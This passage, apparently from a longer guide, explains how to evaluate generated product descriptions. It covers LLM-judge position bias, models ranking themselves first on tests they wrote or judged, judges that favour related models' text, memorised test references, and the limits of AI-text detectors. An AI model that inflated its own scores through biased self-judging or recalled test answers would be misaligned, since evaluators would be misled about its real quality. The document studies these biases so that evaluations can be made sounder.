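Zarei and colleagues found that the layout of the request can determine which position a judge favours. When they made the summaries equal in length and required the judge to pick one, swapping the order changed the preferred summary in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the source article. If this carries over to product text, a judge given the product record followed by two descriptions would tend to favour the first description.

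They think judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality. But by two measures of similarity, the pairs on which judges reversed themselves were hardly more alike than the pairs they judged consistently. A tester therefore can't identify the unreliable pairs by looking for similar texts, and has to run each pair in both orders. Disagreement between orders fell by 44% to 65% when the judge was allowed to answer "equal" and had to reflect on separate criteria before choosing. The study didn't test whether these changes also made judges agree more with people.

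Another common remedy is to count a win only when the judge picks the same description in both orders. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that this removes the unstable pairs without resolving them. Suppose a judge compares descriptions of 100 products and its choice changes with the order for 40 of them. If the generator wins 54 of the remaining 60, its win rate is 90% among those 60, and 74% if the other 40 count as ties worth half a win each. Reporting only the 90% leaves out that the judge had no stable preference for 40 of the products.

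### Eight products on one page

Wording is unusually important when a judge compares two descriptions of the same product, because the judge has little else to go on. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic choice in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. Shopping agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash saw a page of eight competing products, with prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and bought one.

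The researchers then had a model revise the description of one product in each category. The model could see the competitors' sales to these agents and was instructed to appeal to the agent without inventing features. The researchers ran the same 200 arrangements of the page before and after the revision. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. In three quarters of the combinations of category and agent, the change in share wasn't statistically significant, but in a few the gain exceeded 20 points.

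Position often mattered more. The researchers' model of Claude's choices predicts that if Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left column, and Gemini favoured the columns on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

These gains are much smaller than an 89% win rate might suggest, even though the model wrote specifically for the agents. The contrast is only approximate because the two experiments used different models and instructions. Still, a generator that nearly always beats the seller's text in a direct comparison may add only a few points to a product's sales through AI agents. Allouah and colleagues compared each revision with the existing Amazon listing without assuming that a person had written it, so their estimate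 of the gain doesn't depend on who or what wrote the listing.

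## What happens when a model also writes the test, judges it or has seen it?

A generator can affect its own score by writing part of the test, judging the outputs, or learning the references during training. Researchers use "contamination" and "self-bias" for more than one of these, so it helps to explain how each one affects the score.

| What the model does | Path to the score | Example with the steel bottle |
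|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | Model → test material → comparison with the model's output → score | The generator wrote the reference, or the product record that every generator works from |
| Judges the outputs | Model → output → the same model's verdict → score | The generator is also the LLM judge that compares its description with a competitor's |
| Has seen the test | Reference → training data → model → output that repeats the reference → score | The generator memorised the seller's page before the test |

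When a model writes or judges a test, its tendencies carry over into the test. In training-data contamination, test material enters the model instead, which can inflate a score even if people wrote every reference. Each problem can also occur alone. In the 2020 Czech test, for example, ONLINE-B had drafted the reference but BLEU did the scoring, so changing the judge would not have fixed the problem.

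### Three models that each ranked themselves first

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* measured the effects of writing and judging a translation test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo), and all three models translated every passage into English. The model that had written a passage then scored its translations from 1 to 6 without a reference. The researchers converted the scores for each passage into ranks and averaged them, so a lower number is better.

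| Translator | Average rank on Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. The researchers define a model's self-bias as

self-bias = the model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

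For Claude, this is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2, or −0.550. A negative value means the model ranks itself higher than the others rank it.

To measure only the effect of writing the test, the researchers kept the models' passages but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a trained metric that needs no reference.

| Self-bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
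| Model writes and judges the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the test accounted for most of GPT-4.1's combined bias. Claude's bias was about six times as large when it both wrote the test and judged as when it only wrote the test. When the models only judged, using human-written passages, the bias values were −0.302, −0.443 and −0.303. These can't be subtracted from the combined values because the passages were different.

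The scoring used no reference, so matching one can't explain the advantage models had on tests they wrote. One likely cause is that models write passages they can translate easily. Translations scored better when the researchers asked for a passage and its translation together than when they asked for the passage alone. Another likely cause is that a model translates its own faulty passages better than other models do. About 22% of Gemini's passages fell into heavy repetition, and Gemini was better than the other models at turning these into normal English. One passage repeated an Aymara word dozens of times, and Gemini still produced a sensible paragraph about mobile phones.

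A shop would face the same risk if it had a model invent the product records for a test. The model might write records that suit its own way of describing products, even if people wrote all the references.

The measure of self-bias uses the other two models' rankings in place of the truth, but those models favour themselves too. If all three translated equally well and each ranked itself first, every model would have a negative self-bias, partly because the others ranked it too low.

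The effect was also much weaker in languages that the models write well. For translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias stayed within about 0.15 of zero. When the models wrote and judged open-ended questions in English, it was −0.018 for Gemini and 0.005 for Claude, but −0.205 for GPT-4.1. Tests of English product descriptions are closer to this case than to translation from Bemba, so the large values above probably overstate the risk for most shops.

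### Credit for repeated mistakes

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, looked at why models do well on tests they wrote. Their tests had right answers, which made it possible to compare them with tests made by people. They divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models on the same test, and defined self-bias as

self-bias = relative accuracy on the model's own test − relative accuracy on a human-made test

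Here a positive value means that a model's own test inflates its score. Across seven models, the average bias was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. If the group averaged 60% on both mathematics tests, a bias of 0.103 would add about six percentage points to a model's score on its own test.

The researchers then looked at three possible causes. To isolate wrong answers, they kept the human-written questions but had the model write the answer key. To isolate wording, they had the model paraphrase the human questions and kept the human answer key. To isolate the choice of topics, they kept the model's own questions but used OpenAI's o3-mini, in place of people, to reword them and write the answer key.

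| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of topics | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wording | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the three values' sum. That sum is larger than the self-bias measured directly (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so the causes evidently overlap. Wrong answers still mattered most on both tasks. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, so its wrong answer matches the key and counts as correct.

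If a seller doesn't correct a factual error in a generated product description, the error helps the generator that made it, just as the misspelled company name helped ONLINE-B. But when a word-matching metric such as BLEU compares the descriptions, wording probably contributes much more than 9% to 15% of the bias.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by combining several models' tests. The models pooled their topics, reworded one another's questions and checked one another's answers. An algorithm then gave more weight to tests whose results agreed with the combined test. Averaged over all settings, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Mixing the tests accounted for most of the reduction in bias. In mathematics, the changes to topics, wording and answers reduced it from 0.121 to 0.100, mixing reduced it to 0.022, and weighting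 reduced it to 0.014.

### Do judges favour familiar text?

A judge can favour its own writing without recognising it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) suggests that judges favour text that is easy for them to predict, as a model's own text usually is.

They first measured self-preference on 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared two models' answers. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

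That number probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and a good share of the exceptions may have been mistakes. If people picked the worse answer by mistake in 5% of all pairs, a judge that always recognised the better answer would still score about 0.36 on this measure.

To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

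perplexity = exp(−average of log p(each word, given the words before it))

If a model gives every word a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every word a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. (Models actually work with pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

Four of the six open models tested favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, and so did models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For most of the six, the preference was about equally strong whether the judge or another model had written the answer. A model's apparent preference for its own writing could therefore be a preference for predictable text in general. This would fit the product experiment in which models preferred model-written descriptions but showed no clear preference for their own.

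The explanation remains uncertain, partly because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. Predictable answers may also differ from others in ways that affect a judge's decision, such as length. If the explanation is right, a judge could undervalue the details that make a product description useful. A cyclist would learn more from "fits a 74 mm bicycle cage" than from "keeps drinks cold all day", but the judge might prefer the second because it is easier to predict.

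In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) found that self-rating made almost no difference on another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 survey answers in the voices of five invented people, with each answer meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. Claude and GPT-4o then each inferred the ratings from the answers.

| | Claude rates its own texts | GPT-4o rates Claude's texts |
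|---|---|---|
| Matches the intended rating exactly | 73% | 75% |
| Average error, in scale points | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Variance of the errors | 0.213 | 0.229 |

The two models gave the same rating to 86% of the texts. Claude rated its own texts slightly lower than GPT-4o did, which Vera Pichardo takes as a sign of a small self-rating effect in the opposite direction from favouritism.

This result is compatible with the evidence of self-preference because the task was different. Claude had to estimate how satisfied an imagined customer was, and a high rating did not mean that the writing was good. By the same reasoning, it may be fairly safe to let a generator's own model check whether a description states the bottle's capacity, but riskier to ask it which of two descriptions is better. This is only a reasonable guess, because the survey test involved one writer, two raters and no product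 text.

### How a listing gets into the training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, much of it from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages. The archive contains many product pages. *WebFormer* (2022), a paper on extracting information from web pages, used at most 2,000 Common Crawl pages per site because a site like amazon.com might otherwise have dominated the data.

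Many shops also label the name, brand and description on their pages using schema.org, a shared vocabulary for search engines. *On using Product-Specific Schema.org from Web Data Commons* (2020) describes a project that extracts these labelled records from Common Crawl and publishes them as datasets. The same description can therefore reach a model both in a web page and in a dataset.

Developers often can't be sure what is in their training data, because they collect and filter it automatically. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a simple way to spot memorised text. One question in a mathematics test contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, it has very likely trained on the test. With product text, the missing part has to be distinctive, since any model might complete "perfect for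 any" with "occasion".

Memorised text raises a score by an amount that depends on what the model saw in training. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* by training translation models with one billion and eight billion parameters. They found that their training data, which came from public collections, already contained about 10% of the test examples. They removed those examples from the test, then deliberately added other test examples to the training data.

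When the training data contained a source sentence together with its reference, the larger model's BLEU score rose by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by about 9. More copies usually raised the score further. The gains were up to 26 points smaller on a newer test that wasn't in the training data, so most of the improvement was recall. Training on the references alone had little consistent effect. Training on sources and references in separate places raised scores more than references alone did, but less than training on them as pairs.

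A product page usually shows the title and specifications next to the description, so training on the page gives a model something like the test's input together with its answer. This makes product text more like the paired case, but no one appears to have run this experiment on product descriptions.

### A measured case on shopping data

In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured recall on Amazon data, although their systems recommended books instead of describing them. They trained an open language model, Vicuna-7B, on a 10% sample of the data that included some of the test records, then built a recommender on the model. They scored the recommender using AUC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen book a customer liked above one the customer didn't.

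AUC rose from about 0.82 to 0.91 on test records that the model had seen, but only to 0.83 on records that it hadn't seen. The model had learned little that it could apply to other customers or books.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed the leaked Amazon records with six times as much data from other sources. The same recommender's AUC then fell from 0.82 to 0.75, while a competitor's rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and overtook it. Leaked data can therefore reverse a ranking, but recall of the leaked records doesn't explain all of this reversal, because adding only the unrelated data also lowered scores in separate tests on film ratings.

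Zhang and colleagues argue that their method understates the problem, because they changed only a small set of added parameters and a full training run could memorise more. But they also exposed the model to the test at the end of training, and Kocyigit and colleagues found that the effect of a burst of test data fades as training continues. In one case, a spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 after roughly 100,000 more steps. Kocyigit and colleagues suspect that adding test data late exaggerates what happens in practice. Their argument is stronger than Zhang's because they measured the fading directly. They also found that test examples spread evenly through training, as web text would be, left a larger effect than a single burst.

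Contamination matters more for comparisons because models differ greatly in how much they have memorised. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorisation rates of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for the largest Llama 3.1 model on a well-known dataset of film ratings.

A few memorised references can change a close result. KOBE, the Taobao model, was 1.34 ROUGE-L points behind the best generator of clothing descriptions. If it had reproduced 9 of the 500 references word for word, it would have moved ahead.

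Memorisation can also distort measurements of other biases. In *SILENCER*, some models scored lower across the model-made tests than their results on the human-made tests would predict. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training on the human-made tests, which inflated the baseline and made these models' self-bias look smaller than it was.

### Old listings and new ones

A person is more likely to have written an older listing, but models have also had more time to train on it. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) uses Amazon datasets whose reviews and product information date from May 1996 to July 2014. That text has been public for more than a decade, and researchers commonly use these datasets, so a current model may well have trained on them.

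| When the listing went online | Could a model released in 2026 have written it? | Could that model have memorised it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, with an archived copy | No | Yes, and copies have had years to spread |
| 2024 | No, but an older relative could have | Yes |
| After the model's release | Yes | No, unless its developers train it further |

The older listings make a worse test when they have been copied across many sites. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites research showing that models memorise more when they are larger, when a text occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt supplies enough of the text's context. A manufacturer's description of a popular bottle may appear on hundreds of shops' pages, and a test prompt containing the exact product name could be enough for a model to reproduce it. A one-off listing by a small seller is less likely to have been copied so widely.

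Recall can also show up as facts that are missing from the generator's input. Suppose the product record for the steel bottle doesn't describe the lid, but the seller's page from 2012 mentions a bamboo one. A generator that adds "bamboo lid" gains a match with the reference, even though the bottle sold today may have a plastic lid.

### A small model that learned from ChatGPT

A generator's style can also reach the references through another model. *Improving Text Generation for Product Description via Human Behaviour* describes a 2024 system for a shopping app. Its developers asked ChatGPT to write descriptions from product titles, removed the unsuitable ones (about 11%), and used the rest to train T5, an older and generally much smaller model. T5 then wrote descriptions for "hundreds of millions" of products, and the app displayed them.

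The developers had also tried giving ChatGPT the products' attributes, but most of the resulting descriptions didn't relate to those attributes. T5 was therefore trained on texts that ChatGPT had generated from little more than a title. Anything else in those texts came from what ChatGPT had learned in training about such products and from its usual way of describing them.

Once the descriptions were online, the developers trained another model to predict a product's sales per view. They ran it with and without the description, and used the difference between the two predictions as the description's quality score. They then retrained T5 on its own highest-scoring descriptions, and sales per view rose by about 0.1% in a live test. The retraining may have moved T5's style away from ChatGPT's, but T5 had written every description used for it after learning from ChatGPT.

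If a researcher collected references from this app to test a new OpenAI model, any provenance record would list T5, a Google model, as the writer. The references would seem unrelated to the model under test, even though T5 had learned to write descriptions from ChatGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. If the new model still shared some of ChatGPT's habits, it would match the references in places where an unrelated generator wouldn't.

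An LLM judge can have the same kind of hidden connection to the model it judges. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model, and that this bias is harder to detect than previously known biases. If a shop tested T5 with a judge from OpenAI, T5 might score higher because it writes like a model related to the judge, even though a different company made T5. The size of either effect on this app's descriptions is unknown, because its developers evaluated them by human checks and sales rather than by comparing them with references.

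## Can human and generated product text be told apart?

A shop that doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote its listings can try to tell from the wording. The best detectors usually do this well on passages of several hundred words. Product text is harder to classify because much of it is short and formulaic, sellers copy it from manufacturers and from each other, and many sellers now start from a model's draft.

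Nearly all nine words of the seller's line for the steel bottle, "steel bottle 750 ml keeps drinks cold 24 hours", come from the product record. A person or a model could write the same line from that record, and the wording would not show which one had. If 500 shops copied the line from the manufacturer, a detector that misclassifies it will make the same mistake 500 times.

When a seller corrects a machine's draft, there is no single right answer to whether a human or a machine wrote the result. Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that researchers don't have a consistent definition of "LLM-generated text", so people often misunderstand detectors' published results.

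### Four labels instead of two

*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026), a paper on detection, sorts texts into four classes by who created them and who edited them. Similar labels would suit product text.

| Label | Example with the steel bottle | What comes from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | The seller types the description without a model's help | Nothing |
| Machine-edited | The seller writes it and has a chatbot polish it | Some of the wording |
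| Machine-drafted and edited | A listing tool writes it and the seller corrects the number of hours | Most of the wording and the choice of facts |
| Machine-written | The seller publishes the tool's draft unchanged | Everything except the facts the seller supplied |

A label that marks a product description as generated is more useful if it names the model, because a description drafted by one generator distorts a test of that generator more than it distorts a test of two unrelated generators.

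The two middle labels cover everything from a corrected comma to a nearly complete rewrite, so it helps to record the amount of editing too. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses an edit ratio, which is the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into the other, divided by the number of words in the longer version. Suppose a tool drafts "stay refreshed all day with this 750 ml insulated steel bottle" and the seller adds "keeps drinks hot 12 hours". The ratio is five insertions divided by 16 words, or about 0.31.

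*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from the finished text alone, the proportion of words a model edited and how heavily it edited them, then multiplies the two. Light edits to 80% of the words, with an average strength of 0.25, score 0.2, the same as completely rewriting 20% of them. The light edits would spread the model's phrasing through the whole description, whereas the rewriting might be confined to the opening sentence, leaving the seller's specifications intact. The score rose when a model edited a text further, fell when people edited generated text, and barely changed when people edited human writing.

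### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The simplest average the log-probability of each word given the words before it, and flag the text as generated if the average is above a threshold. Binoculars, a more elaborate detector, compares the text's perplexity across two related models. These methods need no training examples, but they are likely to be less reliable on formulaic text, because a phrase like "keeps drinks cold 24 hours" is easy to predict whoever wrote it.

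Other detectors are classifiers trained on texts of known origin. One is Pangram, the commercial detector behind the Etsy estimate. According to NeurIPS (2026), a large AI conference that used Pangram to screen papers, Pangram splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. Most product descriptions would fit into one window, so each would get a single result even if a person had written half of it.

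How well a classifier detects generated text also depends on which models wrote its training examples. In *Which LLMs are Difficult to Detect?*, Thorat and Yang (2024) trained a separate classifier on each model's rewrites of student essays. They then measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a generated essay above a human one. On GPT-4o's essays, the classifier trained on GPT-4o had an AUC of 1.000, but the one trained on Llama 2 13B had only 0.556, where guessing would give 0.5. Commercial detectors can be trained on text from many models, but they may still recognise some models' text better than others'.

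### Error rates on reviews and longer passages

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and matching texts from each of four models. The texts most like product descriptions were 200 Amazon reviews, averaging 80 words. A separate test on passages under 50 words included 67 Amazon reviews. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

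| Detector | Human reviews flagged | Generated reviews missed | Human reviews flagged, under 50 words | Generated reviews missed, under 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 1.9% | 0–1.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 3.0% | 1.5–13.4% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 30.6% | 25.5–51% | 29.5% | 13.4–41.8% |

Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short, so the researchers left it out of that test. The samples of short text are small. Pangram's worst result, a 22% miss rate on short news passages by Claude Opus 4, was two misses in nine passages.

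The choice of thresholds also makes the detectors look more accurate. Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each detector and genre, choosing the value that gave the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate on the test texts themselves. With these thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's text in any genre. With a single threshold for all genres, it missed 30% to 42%, depending on the value. Pangram depended much less on this tuning, and missed 1% to 3% of the same model's text with a single threshold.

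Results from 2026 on longer passages are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three missed at most 1% of the passages that models wrote from a basic prompt. When the models departed from their usual style, the miss rates rose to between 10% and 18%. Miss rates may therefore be higher than the best published figures for a shop whose listing tool follows a house style.

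### Why short text is harder

A detector that averages evidence over the words of a text has a noisier average when there are fewer words, so more human texts cross the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the size of this effect. Suppose a threshold flags a share α of human texts that are n₀ tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words), and human texts have the same average score at every length. At n tokens, the same threshold flags

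1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Here Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x, and z is the point with a share α of the area to its right. A false-positive rate of 1% at 200 tokens rises to 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

They also derive how much text a detector needs to reach a given detection rate. The required length grows with the inverse square of the average difference in score between human and generated tokens. If the stock phrases in product copy halve that difference, the detector needs four times as much text, and changing the threshold can't make up for the smaller difference.

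They then tested real detectors on Wikipedia, news and Amazon reviews, with generated text from two small open models. The table shows the results for Binoculars, the best of the three detectors. They set its single threshold using 200-token texts, and targeted a 5% false-positive rate for all the thresholds.

| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged, single threshold | Generated texts detected, separate threshold for each length |
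|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

Separate thresholds kept the false-positive rate near 5%, but the detectors then missed most short generated texts. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return "not enough text" when it can't reach a minimum detection rate for texts of that length. With a minimum of 80%, none of their detectors would have given a verdict at any length up to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

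Pangram, a stronger type of detector, did far better than this on short Amazon reviews. But it too lost accuracy on shorter text when the NeurIPS organisers ran it on ten papers that ChatGPT had written. On average, it flagged all of a paper at the default window size, 91% with windows of about 100 words and 62% with windows of about 50. Thresholds may explain part of the difference. The organisers describe a cut-off of 0.75, while the 2025 study used a tuned threshold of 0.0077 for Amazon reviews. A shop can't tune a threshold so finely unless it already has descriptions of known origin.

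None of these tests used product descriptions. Reviewers write about their own experience, which probably gives a detector more evidence than a list of specifications does, so error rates may well be higher on descriptions than on reviews.

### Edited text

A detector that only distinguishes human from generated text has to put edited text in one class or the other. The NeurIPS organisers tested how Pangram classifies edited text, using ten human passages of about 100 words. Pangram flagged none of them after a model had proofread or lightly copyedited them, but it did flag passages that a model had written and a person had slightly edited. When a person began a passage and a model completed it, Pangram never flagged it if the model's part was 20% or less.

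If this carries over to product text, a tool's draft with a few corrections will usually count as generated, and a seller's text tidied by a chatbot will count as human. A generated opening sentence in a long, otherwise human description would go unnoticed. Ten passages are too few for reliable rates in any of these cases.

Some detectors add a "mixed" class, and counting it as a detection makes false positives more common. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero rarely gave the label "AI" to essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted its less confident verdicts. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" labels included.

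Text that a model has edited also differs from text that a model has generated. Shan and colleagues compared texts on 14 simple features. Generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than human ones and used words more evenly, and a classifier using only these features was over 90% accurate for most models. After a model edited a human text, vocabulary became only slightly more varied and word use became less even. The features could still separate edited text from generated text, but were much worse at separating edited text from human text. A low score from a detector trained on fully generated text but not on edited text is therefore weak evidence that a seller wrote without help.

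### People and chatbots as judges

A shop could instead ask its staff to pick out the generated descriptions. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell real product reviews from fake ones written by a language model. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and too trusting of fake negative ones. If shoppers are equally suspicious of product descriptions, which are nearly all positive, they will wrongly doubt many that people wrote.

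Results are similar for other kinds of text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged short self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who write with language models every day do much better, at least on non-fiction articles, so a shop that relies on human judges should choose them carefully.

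Meng and colleagues found that language models were no better than people at spotting fake reviews, and sometimes worse. The models tended to classify most reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

Newer models are much better at detecting generated text in general. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 generated ones, most with a target length of 150 to 300 words. The two oldest models, from 2023 and early 2024, averaged 52% accuracy, while the eight from 2026 averaged about 94%. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 99.2%. Models were not consistently better at recognising their own writing than that of other models. The 2025 result for language models is therefore out of date, although the newer study used longer texts and did not repeat the review test.

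In their explanations, the models often cited structured, generic writing as a sign of a machine, and they sometimes mistook generated text for human writing because it contained specific details. Both cues seem unreliable for product text, because a seller's plain list of materials and sizes is structured and generic, and a generator with a full product record can supply many specific details.

### Estimating a share

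A detector that is unreliable on single texts can still give a good estimate of how many texts in a large set are generated, provided that its error rates are known. Let π be the true share of generated texts, t the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The flagged share q combines correct detections and false alarms:

q = πt + (1 − π)f

Solving for the true share gives

π = (q − f)/(t − f)

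If the detector flags 4% of all listings and wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written ones (f), the estimated share of generated listings is 3.7% when it catches 95% of them (t) and 7.1% when it catches 50%. In a random sample of 2,000 listings, chance variation would move the lower estimate by about 0.9 points either way, so uncertainty about t matters more.

Old texts provide an estimate of f. For example, the detector flagged none of the 2,295 older Etsy listings as mostly AI-written, so its false-positive rate for that label was probably below 0.15%. There was no such check on t, because nobody knows which of the newer listings a model wrote. Frey and Ethayarajh cite Jabarian and Imas's independent validation of Pangram, but it included no product descriptions. A shop could measure t by generating descriptions with the tools its sellers use, having people edit some of them in the usual way,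 and running the detector on the results.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages. They estimated the false positive rate from pages collected before 2022 and the miss rate from texts of known origin, and let both vary with features such as language. By their estimate, 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, whereas the Pew survey's detector flagged 10% of English-language pages that July. The correction alone can't explain this gap, because the studies also sampled pages differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out very short ones.

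In their results, Pangram's open model had fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites, so a shop shouldn't rely on error rates measured on other kinds of text.

The correction is little use when the judge is close to guessing. If half the reviews in the 2025 study were fake, an accuracy of 50.8% means that t and f differed by 1.6 percentage points. The correction divides by that difference, 0.016, which multiplies any error in q by more than 60.

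Even when the estimated share is accurate, many individual labels can be wrong. With q at 4%, f at 0.5% and t at 95%, a person wrote about one in eight flagged listings. In the Pew survey, Bestvater and colleagues compared two Pangram detectors on 62,370 pages. The detectors agreed on 96% of the pages, but most pages were easy to classify as human, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, each must have left unflagged roughly a third of the pages that the other flagged. The overall shares were still fairly close because disagreements in opposite directions cancelled out.

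### What filtering leaves behind

Suppose a shop removes every flagged text from its test set and treats the rest as human. If 300 of its 1,000 texts are generated, and the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, the results are:

| | Before filtering | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated texts | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Human texts | 700 | 7 | 693 |
| Total | 1,000 | 247 | 753 |

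About 8% of the remaining texts are still generated. In the earlier illustration based on Czech translations, that share was enough to reverse a lead of about five points when all the contaminated references were one system's unedited drafts. A weaker detector barely helps, since with the rates Binoculars achieved at 50 tokens, 26% of the remaining texts would be generated.

The generated texts that remain aren't a random sample either. Suppose generators A and B each wrote 150 of the 300 generated texts, so that their advantages roughly cancel out. If the detector catches 96% of A's texts and 64% of B's, the overall rate is still 80%, but the filtered set contains 6 texts by A and 54 by B. Filtering has reduced the contamination, but nearly all of what remains favours B.

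Filtering also removes human texts that read like a model's. The share removed can be small overall but high for one kind of writing. With a threshold based on mixed text of 50 tokens, the simplest detector that Janga and Zhan tested flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia but only 0.8% from news. If a detector similarly mistakes specification lists for generated text, the filtered set will contain too few of them, and a generator's plain, factual descriptions will match fewer references. More generally, the remaining human references will be those least like typical model output, so a reference-based metric will penalise a generator for that style even where good human sellers share it.

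### Other evidence of origin

Web archives can show that a text existed by a certain date. Epoch AI took its blog and fiction passages from copies that the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had saved before 2022, and checked their wording against the source. A shop could check its older product descriptions the same way. A matching copy rules out later rewrites, but the original text may still have come from a template or a translation program. The archive may also never have saved the page.

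A marketplace's log of its own writing tool is more direct evidence. If the log holds the draft, the published text and the name of the model, the marketplace can calculate the edit ratio without a detector. Amazon and eBay must keep some records like this, since they report how many listings sellers have made with their tools, but outside researchers generally can't see them. The log also doesn't record text pasted in from another chatbot, so a description with no logged draft wasn't necessarily written by a person.

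Version histories could help identify text from outside tools. NeurIPS gave authors a chance to supply one for each of 123 suspect papers, with versions saved before and after the AI edits. Few sellers are likely to keep such a history for a product page.

Disclosure labels are easier to collect, but they depend on people answering honestly and understanding the question the same way. The conference's organisers concluded that authors' declarations weren't enough. They rejected 22 papers in which Pangram had flagged at least half of the text and whose authors had denied using AI or left the question unanswered. A seller's statement that a tool wrote a product description is probably more reliable than a statement that no tool did, because sellers have little reason to claim AI help they didn't have. A seller who only used a chatbot to fix the grammar could reasonably answer either way, unless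 the form offers graded labels.

A generator can also watermark its text by slightly favouring certain words, which a later test can count. This could identify text from a tool that adds watermarks, even after the text leaves the marketplace. But the test needs enough words to tell the watermark from chance, and a nine-word description that mostly repeats the product record gives the generator few words to choose freely.

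## How can generators be evaluated when the references are in doubt?

A shop that can't establish who wrote its listings can still run a useful test of a text generator by measuring how much the result depends on who wrote the references, or by paying people to write new references. It can also use methods that need no references, such as LLM judges, checks against the product record and experiments on shoppers.

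### Keep the references and test the dependence

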